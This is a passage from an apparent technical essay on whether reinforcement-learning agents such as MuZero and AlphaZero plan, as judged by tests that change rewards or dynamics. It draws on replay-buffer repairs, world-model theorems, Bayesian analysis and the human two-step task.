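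In the revised test, an agent is adaptive if its average return comes close to the best possible in both Phase 1 and Phase 2. If it does so only in Phase 1, it is non-adaptive, and if it fails in Phase 1, the test does not classify it. This weakens the earlier comparison between MuZero and Sarsa. Both had a regret above 0, so neither adapted fully, and the gap between their regrets (2.24 and 7.30) may partly reflect how fast each relearns.

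Small design choices can determine whether a method adapts. Wan and colleagues compared three methods with learned models on a version of the grid in which a quarter of moves go in a random direction. The only method that adapted used a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen state at every time step. A method that used the same kind of model but updated only the agent's current state failed, as did one that used a two-step model with random updates. All three had performed about equally well in Phase 1.

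Sarsa, which has no model, earned more in Phase 2 than the two failed model-based methods, so a ranking by score would have placed it above them. Sarsa kept heading for T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Their models had changed their behaviour enough that they abandoned the old goal, but they did not find the new one.

From these results and from tests of larger systems, Wan and colleagues identified four causes of failure:

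1. The agent plans with a value function but updates it only for the state it is in. During Phase 2, values elsewhere still reflect the old reward.
2. The model's predictions depend on the policy that the agent followed during training, as in the two-step model.
3. The agent trains its model on a large store of old recordings, and the outdated ones interfere with the new ones.
4. The agent trains a neural network on a small store that soon contains only recent experience, and the network forgets the rest of the environment.

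Wan and colleagues believe that the first cause partly explains MuZero's result. Part of the value target for each recorded state is an estimate that the search computed when the state was recorded. In Phase 2 MuZero makes no new recordings outside the area around T1, so the targets for states elsewhere are still based on T1 being worth 4, however often MuZero trains on them. This argument follows from how the program works, but they did not test it by changing MuZero's targets. The variant MuZero Reanalyse repeats the search on old recordings to produce fresh targets, which should remove this obstacle, but the model could still learn outdated rewards from those recordings.

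Tests of PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn models from camera images, revealed the third and fourth causes. PlaNet searches over action sequences each time it acts, while DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy. Both had to move the tip of a simulated two-part arm to one of two targets, and neither adapted. When they kept their old recordings, their models overestimated the reward at T1. When the experimenters cleared the stored recordings at the start of Phase 2 and replaced them with recordings of random behaviour, DreamerV2's model learned the correct reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the space became completely wrong. Clearing the recordings also required knowing when the change happened, which the agents had no way of being told.

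Wan and colleagues built one method that passed on Mountain Car, even when half of all actions were random. They modified linear Dyna, an older algorithm that updates its values using predictions from a learned model. Their version applied these updates to states the agent had visited, and it represented states so that learning about one had little effect on others. When they replaced its linear functions with neural networks, it failed because of outdated recordings or forgetting.

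### Repairs, and a region that becomes slippery

The next two repairs dealt with the recordings. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, the agent deletes old recordings only from the neighbourhood of each new one. New experience near T1 then replaces the outdated rewards there without deleting recordings of other places. A network decides which states are neighbours, having learned from random exploration to place states close together if few actions separate them.

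With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. DreamerV2's estimate of the reward at T1 fell to about 1, the correct value, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary store. With a small ordinary store, the estimate at T1 was also correct, but the model had forgotten the reward at T2. So an inability to use a corrected model did not cause the original agents' failures, at least in these fairly short tasks. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, and longer tasks would be harder to plan.

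In a small grid world, some agents with large ordinary replay buffers came close to the best return early in Phase 2 and then got worse. At first the buffer held enough new data to correct the reward at T1 and enough old data to preserve the rest of what the model had learned. As the old data dropped out, the model lost that earlier learning. These agents would have looked adaptive if the experiment had ended near their peak.

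*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model itself. Its agent groups states by reward, which in practice always produced three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. When the agent receives an unfamiliar reward, it deletes the old recordings for that group and updates only the corresponding part of the model. In one version, each group has its own complete model, which takes three times the memory and computing time. A less demanding version shares one network but has a separate reward output for each group. Both versions adapted faster than agents with local forgetting.

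Both repairs suit changes in reward better than changes in dynamics. The local-forgetting paper points out that new dynamics can alter how many actions separate two states, so the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours. Alver and colleagues' agent detects a change through an unusual reward. A robot that falls off a collapsed bridge receives a reward of 0, as it does on most ordinary steps, so this method might miss the change.

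Alver and colleagues also introduced LoCA2, a variant of the test that does change the dynamics. In Phase 2, the area around T1 becomes slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2. Rewards are noisy throughout, and the average reward at T1 still falls from 4 to 1. They report a pattern of results similar to that on the standard test, with partial models adapting fastest.

But an agent probably does not need to learn the new dynamics to pass. The agent cannot leave the area around T1, so slipping there mainly delays its arrival. The lower reward alone makes T2 the better goal from most of the environment. Also, the version of the partial-model agent that uses less computation freezes everything except one reward output during Phase 2, so it cannot have learned that the area is slippery.

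A stricter test would keep the rewards the same and change the dynamics so that the best choice reverses. For example, the robot learns about the collapse on the bridge and then returns to the fork. The depot is still worth 10, so the robot turns right only if something it learned about the bridge's new dynamics affects its decision at the fork.

### MuZero in new levels and tasks

DeepMind researchers have tested MuZero more extensively in unfamiliar environments that follow familiar rules. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero Reanalyse on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate new levels automatically, and tested it on unseen levels. An unseen level can have a new layout and appearance, but walls still block movement and coins still earn points.

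MuZero averaged 0.50 on new levels, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), while a closely matched Q-learning agent without a model averaged 0.36. Planning accounts for only part of this difference, because the Q-learning agent's score rose to 0.45 when it also learned a value-equivalent model as an extra training task but did not plan with it. This closed almost two thirds of the gap, apparently because learning to predict rewards and values helped the network represent its observations.

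Training the model to predict more than rewards and values helped further. Adding a loss for reconstructing the screen raised MuZero's score to 0.57, and a loss for predicting its own future latent states raised it to 0.64. These losses made little difference with only 10 training levels but helped substantially with 100 or more, when the agent had seen enough variety to learn general rules.

Anand and colleagues also looked at what plain MuZero's model contained, using a decoder that could not influence the rest of the network. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, the latent state for the current screen held the character's precise position, but the one predicted five steps ahead did not. When trained with the reconstruction loss, the model kept track of the character. Anand and colleagues suggest that in varied environments, it may be hard to learn from reward alone even the parts of the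 dynamics that matter for reward. The definition of value equivalence allows a model to ignore most of the environment, but in practice the model may still fail to learn the part it needs.

New tasks were harder than new levels. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm learns to handle objects, and each task has its own reward function. After training on 10 tasks, MuZero succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on those tasks and 26.5 percent on new ones without further training. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded 77.2 percent of the time on those and 17.7 percent on new ones. The Q-learning agent did worse on new tasks, succeeding 6.8 percent of the time after training on 10 tasks and 10.8 percent after training on 45. The reconstruction loss made almost no difference this time.

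Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor transfer. The model learns mostly from behaviour suited to the training tasks, and its training favours features that matter for those tasks' rewards. The agent also has to find out what the new task rewards, so it might fail even with a perfect model of how the arm moves. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Meta-World, like LoCA, changes the reward and keeps the dynamics, while Procgen changes the layout and keeps the rules.

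### Correct models with outdated networks

No published experiment appears to have trained MuZero under one set of dynamics, then changed them and measured whether its behaviour adapts. The closest work uses its predecessor AlphaZero, which searches with a simulator. Experimenters can give the simulator the new rules and leave the neural network unchanged, so the model is correct and only the network's policy prior and value estimates are out of date.

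*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) did this with a board game in which a brick occupies one square. AlphaZero trained with the brick in a single position won all 100 games against a perfect opponent in one variant and lost all 100 in another. Versions trained with two or three brick positions won every game in both. In a larger comparison of 490 games, the share of wins rose from 28 percent with one training position to 62 percent with two and 90 percent with three.

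In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) examined why such agents fail. They used 8-by-8 mazes with two horizontal walls, each with an opening on the left or right. They trained AlphaZero with the openings in one arrangement, then tested it with one or both moved. The search used the new maze as its model, but the network received only the agent's coordinates, so its recommendations and value estimates could not account for the moved openings.

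AlphaZero failed when both openings switched sides, and a relatively large number of simulations did not help much. Removing the policy prior improved its results in some of the mazes where only one opening had moved, but the results were still poor. Its value estimates still came from the old maze and directed the search towards openings that no longer existed.

The search corrects such an error very slowly. Suppose the network assigns a high value to a square in front of a closed opening. When the simulated agent tries to walk through, it stays where it is, and the value is only discounted by one more step. With the discount factor of 0.95 used here, ten failed attempts in a row still leave about 60 percent of the original estimate. The search can therefore spend most of its simulations walking into a wall, even though its model represents the wall correctly.

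Tamassia and Böhmer kept the same network and the same model and changed only the search. The new search always followed the action with the highest estimated value, reused the previous search tree after each move, and never returned to a square it had already visited on the same simulated path. With these changes the agent found near-optimal routes in all the test mazes, even with few simulations. When repeated squares were allowed, performance in the reversed mazes fell to nearly zero, and a search of 512 nodes from a square near the obstacle never got beyond it.

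So an agent can plan with a correct model and still fail to adapt, because outdated value estimates misdirect its search. MuZero has the same kind of policy prior and value function, and in a changed maze its dynamics function would also be outdated. It would have learned the positions of the old openings, so the search might not encounter the new wall at all.

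## Does failing the test show that an agent does not plan?

The argument from a failed test is short. Planners adapt when the dynamics change, this agent did not adapt, so it does not plan. The conclusion follows, but planners adapt only if several other things go right:

1. The agent's model registers the change, so that its predictions are correct wherever the decision depends on them.
2. The value estimates it stored before the change still hold, or it updates them.
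3. Its search considers enough actions, and looks far enough ahead, to find the difference.
4. It takes the action that the search favours.

A failed test therefore shows that the agent doesn't plan or that at least one of these conditions was not met. In Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes, AlphaZero had a correct model and failed because its stored values were out of date.

### A planner with the right values and a false model

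Correcting the prediction that changed may not be enough to meet the condition about the model. Take a small environment with a discount factor of 0.9. In the starting state $s_0$, action $a$ leads to $s_1$ and action $b$ leads to $s_3$. The only way on from $s_1$ is an exit with a reward of 10, and the only way on from $s_3$ is an exit with a reward of 6. Some runs begin instead in $s_2$, which also leads to an exit with a reward of 10. The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ are like two bridges to the same depot.

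The agent's model is correct except that it predicts the wrong bridge, $s_2$, after action $a$. This error does not change any value. Action $a$ is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ in both the model and the environment, and $b$ is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ in both. Since every policy has its correct value, the model is proper value equivalent for all policies, so planning with it is optimal by the theorem of Grimm and colleagues. The planner takes $a$ and earns 9.

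The experimenters then reroute $s_1$ to an exit with a reward of 0. They start the agent in $s_1$ a few times so that it can correct its model's entry for that state, then put it back in $s_0$. The model doesn't predict $s_1$ after either action, so the planner still computes 9 for $a$ and 5.4 for $b$, takes $a$, and receives no reward. A stored-policy agent that learned to take $a$ before the change does the same.

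Suppose they reroute $s_2$ instead, and the agent corrects its entry for $s_2$. The planner now computes a value of 0 for $a$, so it switches to $b$ and earns 5.4, even though $a$ still leads to $s_1$ and is still worth 9. The stored-policy agent still takes $a$ and earns 9.

The same planner can also pass the test. If the experimenters leave both bridges unchanged and raise the reward for leaving $s_3$ to 12, the value of $b$ becomes 10.8. The model correctly predicts where $b$ leads, so the planner makes the right choice and switches to $b$. The table shows the action each agent takes in $s_0$ and the reward it receives.

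| Change | Planner, faithful model | Planner, false model | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$, 9 | $a$, 9 | $a$, 9 |
| $s_1$ now pays 0 | $b$, 5.4 | $a$, 0 | $a$, 0 |
| $s_2$ now pays 0 | $a$, 9 | $b$, 5.4 | $a$, 9 |
| $s_3$ now pays 12 | $b$, 10.8 | $b$, 10.8 | $a$, 9 |

Someone who tested only the change to $s_1$ could not tell the planner with the false model from the stored policy. Testing the change to $s_2$ as well and adding up the scores would make things worse, because the stored policy earns 9 over the two tests and the planner 5.4. (Sarsa came out ahead of two failed planners in much the same way in the grid of Wan and colleagues.)

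The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. The stored policy never changes in $s_0$, because the agent has had no new experience there. The planner abandons a good route just after learning that $s_2$ has become worthless, although the route doesn't go through $s_2$. That mistake is hard to explain unless the agent predicted $s_2$ after $a$ and used the prediction when it chose. The mistake doesn't quite prove this, because learning about one state in a neural network can also change the outputs for others. But if that were the cause, the agent's choices should also be disturbed by changes to states that are on neither the real route nor the one the model wrongly predicts. A planner with this model would ignore those changes.

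### Uncertainty, old values and narrow searches

A planner with a faithful model may also have good reason not to switch. Suppose it has only weak evidence about the exit from $s_1$ and gives probability $p$ to its still paying 10, and $1-p$ to its paying 0. Action $a$ is then worth $9p$, and the best available choice is worth

$$\max(9p,\ 5.4)$$

The planner should switch only if $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.7$ it takes $a$. If the exit has changed, it earns nothing and fails the test, even though it planned correctly on the evidence it had.

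*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) treats this problem in general. Its planner keeps a joint probability distribution over its current state and the version of the environment it is in. The paper shows that the best achievable value over a finite number of steps is a convex, piecewise linear function of those probabilities, just as $\max(9p, 5.4)$ is flat up to $p = 0.6$ and then rises in a straight line. Established methods for planning with incomplete information rely on this property, so they still apply. However, the planner must already represent the changed environment as a possibility. An agent whose model contains only the gravity it trained under cannot assign a probability to any other gravity.

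Old value estimates can cause a failure even when the model is faithful and certain. If the planner looks one step ahead from $s_0$ and relies on its stored value of 10 for $s_1$, it computes 9 for $a$ whatever its model now predicts about the exit. Looking two steps ahead would fix this example. In longer tasks, a deeper search may help very little until it reaches the changed part. With a discount factor of 0.997, a wrong value 50 steps away still has 86 percent of its weight.

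A low prior can also keep the search from trying the better action, even when the familiar one has become worthless. Suppose that MuZero's policy prior gives $a$ a probability of 0.99 and $b$ 0.01, and that after the change to $s_1$ the model and the values are both perfect. Both actions then count as 0, so by MuZero's scoring rule, without the random noise it adds during training, $b$ overtakes $a$ only when

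$$0.01 > \frac{0.99}{1 + N(s_0,a)}$$

which takes more than 98 visits to $a$. A search of 50 simulations would end without trying $b$ once.

Finally, the action may not come from the search. MuZero with a single simulation follows its prior, and at higher temperatures it sometimes takes an action that the search ranked second.

Some agents fail for reasons that have little to do with planning. In the third phase of Wan and colleagues' test, direct experience should be enough for an agent to learn to choose the better target, but a DreamerV2 agent that kept its old recordings stayed with the inferior one even after much longer training. Wan and colleagues think this phase is worth running because it can identify methods that cannot learn the second task at all, or whose learning rate or exploration has shrunk too far for them to adapt to anything.

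### How far a failure should lower belief in planning

A little probability theory shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a researcher starts out undecided and gives a probability of 0.5 to the agent's being a planner. An agent that doesn't plan fails the test with probability 0.95, and so does a planner with an unfaithful model. A planner with a faithful model fails with probability 0.1. These numbers are only illustrative. If a fraction $u$ of planners have unfaithful models, a planner's overall chance of failing is

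$$f = 0.95u + 0.1(1-u)$$

and the probability that an agent plans, given that it failed, is

$$P(\text{plans} \mid \text{fails}) = \frac{0.5 f}{0.5 f + 0.5 \times 0.95}$$

With $u = 0.1$, $f$ is 0.185, and failing the test lowers the probability that the agent plans from 0.5 to 0.16. With $u = 0.8$, $f$ is 0.78, and the probability falls only to 0.45.

| Planners with unfaithful models | Belief in planning after a failure | Belief in planning after a pass |
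|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When many planners have unfaithful models, a pass is much better evidence about planning than a failure. Even if 80 percent of planners have such models, a pass raises the probability of planning to 0.81, because under these assumptions few agents pass without planning. A failure is still strong evidence that the agent does not plan with a faithful model. In the 80 percent case, it lowers the probability that the agent does so from 0.1 to about 0.01. Researchers can then be confident that the agent lacks either planning or a faithful model, or both, though they can't tell which.

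The fraction $u$ depends on the test as well as on the agent. The false model in the example causes a failure when $s_1$ or $s_2$ changes but not when $s_3$ does, so $u$ depends on how many planners have errors relevant to the particular change. MuZero's measured errors grow as behaviour becomes less familiar, which suggests that $u$ could be large for tests that require unfamiliar behaviour.

How likely an agent is to plan after failing the test also depends on how likely it was to plan before the test. For MuZero, that starting probability is close to 1 rather than 0.5 because its code visibly includes a search, so no failed test should lower it much. A failure is instead evidence about MuZero's model, its value estimates or how far its search reaches.

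### What robustness to change requires

How common unfaithful models are depends partly on what agents must be able to do. Two theorems from DeepMind researchers show that some kinds of competence require an accurate model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) concerns agents that cope with many changes to their environment. It describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. With such a network, one can predict the effect of setting a variable from outside, which is usually not possible from observed frequencies alone.

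The agent makes one decision to maximize a known utility. Experimenters then alter the environment with local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing it or shifting it by a constant. They may also choose among several interventions at random. They tell the agent what they have done, and it must decide well without retraining. According to the theorem, if the agent decides optimally after every such change, then for almost all tasks its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal network of everything that influences its utility.

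The proof looks for the points at which the best decision flips. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it gives a utility of 0.5 in any weather, and leaving it at home gives 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Experimenters make it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is $r$, going without an umbrella is worth $(1-q)(1-r)$. If the agent starts taking the umbrella once $q$ passes 0.375, then

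$$0.625\,(1-r) = 0.5$$

and $r$ must be 0.2. Its choices have revealed the chance of rain, although nobody measured the weather. With more variables, further mixtures of interventions reveal the other probabilities and the arrows.

The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that alters the spread of outcomes but never the average. The theorem also assumes that at least one change in the environment affects the best decision. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the reverse, that an accurate causal network is enough to find good decisions after any change of this kind.

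The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, as taking an umbrella has no effect on the rain. This rules out Markov decision processes, including every maze and game discussed so far, because actions in them earn reward by changing the state. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version of the result for tasks in which actions affect the environment.

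These theorems show that a robust agent must have an accurate causal model. They therefore predict that an agent without one will fail some dynamics-change tests, even if it plans. For example, the planner with the mixed-up bridges falls 5.4 short of the best choice after the change to $s_1$ and 3.6 short after the change to $s_2$. The theorems do not guarantee that an agent that plans will be robust.

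Richens and Everitt also describe an easier test than most agents face, because the experimenters tell the agent about the change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a known treatment. A good doctor can work out how the treatment affects the symptoms and adjust. A doctor who hasn't heard about the treatment may misread the symptoms, but that would be poor evidence that the doctor can't reason about causes.

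### What pursuing many goals requires

The other theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and dynamics that never change. The agent observes the state and receives a goal made up of as many as $n$ steps in order, such as "reach this state, then take this action, then arrive in that state". For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

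$$\left| \hat P - P \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one that succeeds half as often as it could.

We can estimate a transition probability by offering the agent bets. A goal can give the agent two ways to succeed and let it choose between them with its first action. One requires that a given action in a given state lead to a particular next state at most $k$ times in 100 tries, and the other requires that it do so more than $k$ times. A competent agent chooses the more likely one, so if its choice flips when $k$ reaches 70, the transition probability is about 0.7. Such bets are impossible with single-step goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes even if its policy contains no information about the transition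 probabilities.

The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model and "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", so it does not prove that general agents plan. An agent that looked up its actions in a huge table, which listed a good action for every state and every goal, would meet the theorem's conditions without planning. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. In the extended proof, the agent can succeed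 at the betting goals by correctly judging which outcome is more likely and then moving at random after its first action.

So an agent can encode an accurate model in its policy without planning, and the agent in the two-bridge example plans with an inaccurate one.

MuZero usually trains for one reward in one game, so it doesn't meet the assumption about many goals. How much a policy for a single reward reveals is the subject of work by Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Starting from complete uncertainty about the dynamics, they ask how much one learns from being told which deterministic policy is optimal. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly

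$$n \log_2 m \ \text{bits}$$

This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. In the maze with 104 squares and four actions, the policy carries 208 bits of information, whereas a full description of the dynamics has 42,848 free probabilities. An agent may learn more than its policy shows, but it doesn't need much more to play optimally for one reward.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average rather than on every goal. It also notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes internal states when none of its goals depend on the difference. For example, the two bridges have the same value, so an agent that cares only about the payment doesn't need to tell them apart. If it also had the goal of reaching $s_1$, the mistake would show at once, because its model contains no action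 that leads there.

The theorems, then, give no reason to expect a faithful model in a planner trained on a single reward, and $u$ may well be high. They do give a reason to expect accurate transition probabilities in an agent that can pursue a wide range of long goals, so a failed test should be stronger evidence against planning in such an agent. However, Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals. Suppose two lamps always go on and off together because one controls the other. The transition probabilities are the same whichever lamp is in control, so an agent can use them to reach any goal without learning how the lamps are wired. If someone disconnects one lamp, the effect on the other depends on the wiring. A planner with perfect transition probabilities for the original environment could predict this effect wrongly until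 it saw the result.

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts well according to its own model, which may be false. The same series of bets then recovers that model, including its errors. But this result assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so the result can't be used to show that the agent has one. They note about similar theorems in decision theory that one can fit beliefs and a utility function even to purely random choices.

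### Planning in name only

One might object that MuZero does little planning in the first place. Experiments by He and colleagues without the policy prior showed that its search works well only near the policy it has already learned. They also cite later work in which an improved version of the search played Go well with only two or four simulations per move, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. On this view, the search is an elaborate way of following a stored policy, and it is correct to conclude from a failed test that the agent does not plan.

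He et al. partly share this view. They speculate that MuZero succeeds because its model gives it a more powerful way to represent policies and values. The model's role would then be similar to its role in "model-free planning", which uses networks that are structured like a planning procedure but trained only to produce good outputs.

However, their own results show that the search contributes something. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, search improved on the prior without the value network, so the improvement must have come from the rewards that the model predicted. Full MuZero, which includes the value network, did substantially better than its prior throughout training in all three environments, though some of that improvement may have come from the value network.

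Staying close to familiar behaviour is also sensible for a planner whose model is unreliable elsewhere. He et al. describe the prior as an indirect way to account for the model's uncertainty. A hiker with a map of only one valley can still plan a route through it, rather than follow one out of habit, even though the hiker would be lost in the next valley.

The definition of planning used here sets no minimum for how many steps the agent looks ahead, so it includes the two-step searches that were enough to train a good prior in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. This planning is limited because it can respond only to changes within two steps and depends on stored values for everything beyond them.

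But the definition does require the agent to compare alternatives, so the objection is partly right. In the search with a prior of 0.99 for $a$ and 50 simulations, MuZero examines many futures that begin with $a$ and none that begin with $b$. It doesn't compare the two, so it isn't planning between them, and correcting the model's prediction about $b$ could not change the decision. With a prior of 0.6 and 0.4, the same program would try both actions within a few simulations, so the correction could matter. We should therefore ask whether MuZero plans for a particular decision. It may do so when the prior is evenly balanced but not when the prior strongly favors one move.

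In dynamics-change tests, experimenters usually choose a change that makes a well-practised action bad. The prior is most concentrated on well-practised actions, so they may be testing a planner on the very decisions where it plans least.

### Passing without planning

Passing the test does not show that an agent plans either, because feedback is enough in many tasks. Suppose an agent has a stored policy that lists a direction for every square of a maze, and experimenters make the floor slippery. When the agent slips, it follows the direction listed for the square it lands on. It arrives a little later than before, without computing the consequences of its actions.

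Training on varied dynamics can produce the same result even when the best action changes. For example, the agent in *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* picks one of its pretrained policies after a few steps. Richens and Everitt's argument applies to such agents if they do well after every change, whether they infer the change for themselves or ignore it. Their policies must then encode an accurate causal model, but this isn't evidence that they use it to compare actions. Wan and colleagues list other things an agent might carry over from the old environment, such as useful features, ready-made sequences of actions and general knowledge about how to learn.

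The belief calculation assumes that an agent that doesn't plan passes only 5 percent of the time. If 10 percent of planners have unfaithful models, a pass then raises the probability of planning from 0.5 to 0.94. If varied training raises the pass rate of agents that don't plan to 50 percent, a pass raises the probability of planning only to 0.62.

An agent can even do well in the second phase because it learned badly in the first. In Mountain Car, Wan and colleagues ran one version of their adaptive method with too little exploration, and in most runs it found only the less valuable goal during the first phase. They then lowered the reward at the other goal, so the goal the agent had found became the better one, and it did well in the second phase without changing its behaviour. The test excludes such cases by requiring a near-best return in the first phase.

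## Wrong models mistaken for missing planning in people

Psychologists can't directly inspect the algorithm a person uses to make decisions, so they infer planning from the person's choices, usually assuming that they know which model a planner would use. The best-known experiment is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. The task changes the rewards but not the dynamics, so it doesn't test how people respond to changed dynamics. But researchers have argued for years about whether its results show a lack of planning or planning with a wrong model.

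### Common and rare transitions

Each trial begins with a choice between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to state $a$ 70 percent of the time and to state $b$ otherwise, and B does the reverse. In the state they reach, participants choose again between two options and either win money or don't. The chances of winning drift slowly throughout the experiment, so participants have to keep learning, but the transition probabilities stay fixed.

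Suppose a participant picks A, lands in $b$ through a rare transition, and wins. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices picks A again. Psychologists call this model-free learning and associate it with habit. In the terms used here, it is a stored policy that experience keeps adjusting. A planner notices that $b$ now looks better and that B is the more reliable way to get there, so the planner switches. If $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ are the current values of the two states, the planner's preference for A over B is

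$$Q(A) - Q(B) = \big[0.7V(a) + 0.3V(b)\big] - \big[0.3V(a) + 0.7V(b)\big] = 0.4\,\big[V(a) - V(b)\big]$$

A win in $a$ therefore favours A, and a win in $b$ counts against it.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Common transition, no win | Leans towards B | Leans towards B |
| Rare transition, win | Repeats A | Leans towards B |
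| Rare transition, no win | Leans towards B | Repeats A |

Researchers take it as a sign of habit if winning makes people more likely to repeat their choice regardless of the transition, and as a sign of planning if the effect of winning reverses after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found both signs in the group as a whole. The habit effect was reliable in 14 people, the planning effect in 10, and both in 7. The researchers then fitted a hybrid algorithm that chooses using a weighted average of a planner's values and a model-free learner's values. The median weight on the planner's values was 39 percent.

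### Planners that look partly habitual

Those percentages assume that the planning part uses the right model. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that participants often have a wrong one. *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a conference poster (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), reports simulations of agents that always plan but misunderstand the task.

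One of these agents wrongly assumes that a particular first symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever follows it. If the unlucky symbol is B, the agent's preference for A becomes

$$\big[0.7V(a) + 0.3V(b)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.3V(a) + 0.7V(b)\big] = 0.55V(a) - 0.05V(b)$$

For a planner with the correct model, the two coefficients are 0.4 and −0.4, so the effects of winning after common and rare transitions cancel out on average. They don't cancel for this agent, which mostly avoids B. When it picks A, a win after a common transition increases its tendency to repeat A by eleven times as much as a win after a rare transition decreases it. So on average, winning makes the agent more likely to repeat its choice, which is supposed to be the sign of habit. This agent has the right transition probabilities and the wrong values, the reverse of a value-equivalent model.

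A second agent learns four times as fast from what happens after a common transition as after a rare one, but has no false belief about luck. The two effects again fail to cancel. When Feher da Silva and Hare applied the standard analyses to the simulated choices, both agents appeared to mix planning and habit, although both only planned.

They also tested people, using stories to explain why rare transitions happen. In one version, participants played musicians who travelled by magic carpet to one of two mountains. Each carpet normally flew to its own mountain, but strong winds sometimes forced it to land on the other. A second version used spaceships. The probabilities were the same as in the original task, so planning earned no more reward than before. The comparison data came from the original experiment and a larger replication in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016).

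| Version of the task | Participants | Median planning weight | Middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Larger replication | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 24 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

The planning effect in the choices themselves was 5.9 times larger with either story than in the larger replication. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a post about the 2020 paper, the researchers say they rewrote their instructions only to reduce confusion and did not expect the new ones to remove the evidence of model-free learning.

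This result doesn't by itself show that the earlier participants were planning with wrong models. A story might raise the planning weight by correcting someone's model, or by encouraging someone to plan who otherwise wouldn't.

In the spaceship task, different first-stage pictures could represent the same choice. A habit attached to one picture should not carry over to another, but winning affected later choices about equally whether or not the picture was the same. This is some evidence that the remaining reward effect wasn't habit, and Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that it came from a wrong model. They also found that the hybrid algorithm fitted people's choices poorly, so a planning weight of 0.79 doesn't necessarily mean that the other 21 percent was habit.

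### A replication with less planning

A later preregistered replication gave the carpet story to 59 people. Their choices showed a mixture of planning and habit, with a significantly lower planning weight than in the original carpet experiment. Excluding everyone who had answered a question about the task incorrectly did not meaningfully change the results. Another 59 people did a version in which the options always stayed in the same place on the screen, so choosing a given symbol always took the same hand movement. Winning had a somewhat larger effect on repetition in this version ($p = 0.039$, one-sided), as one would expect if some of the effect came from learned movements, but the fitted planning weight barely changed.

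So misunderstanding the instructions probably doesn't explain all of the apparently habitual behavior. But the questionnaire can't rule out every wrong model, because a person who learns less from rare transitions, as the simulated planner does, could describe the carpets and winds perfectly and still look partly habitual.

People may also know how the task works without using that knowledge. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs in people's mouse movements that they had learned a task's structure even when their choices didn't reflect it. Such people have a model but don't plan with it, which is the opposite of Feher da Silva and Hare's explanation.

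### Agents that imitate the planning pattern

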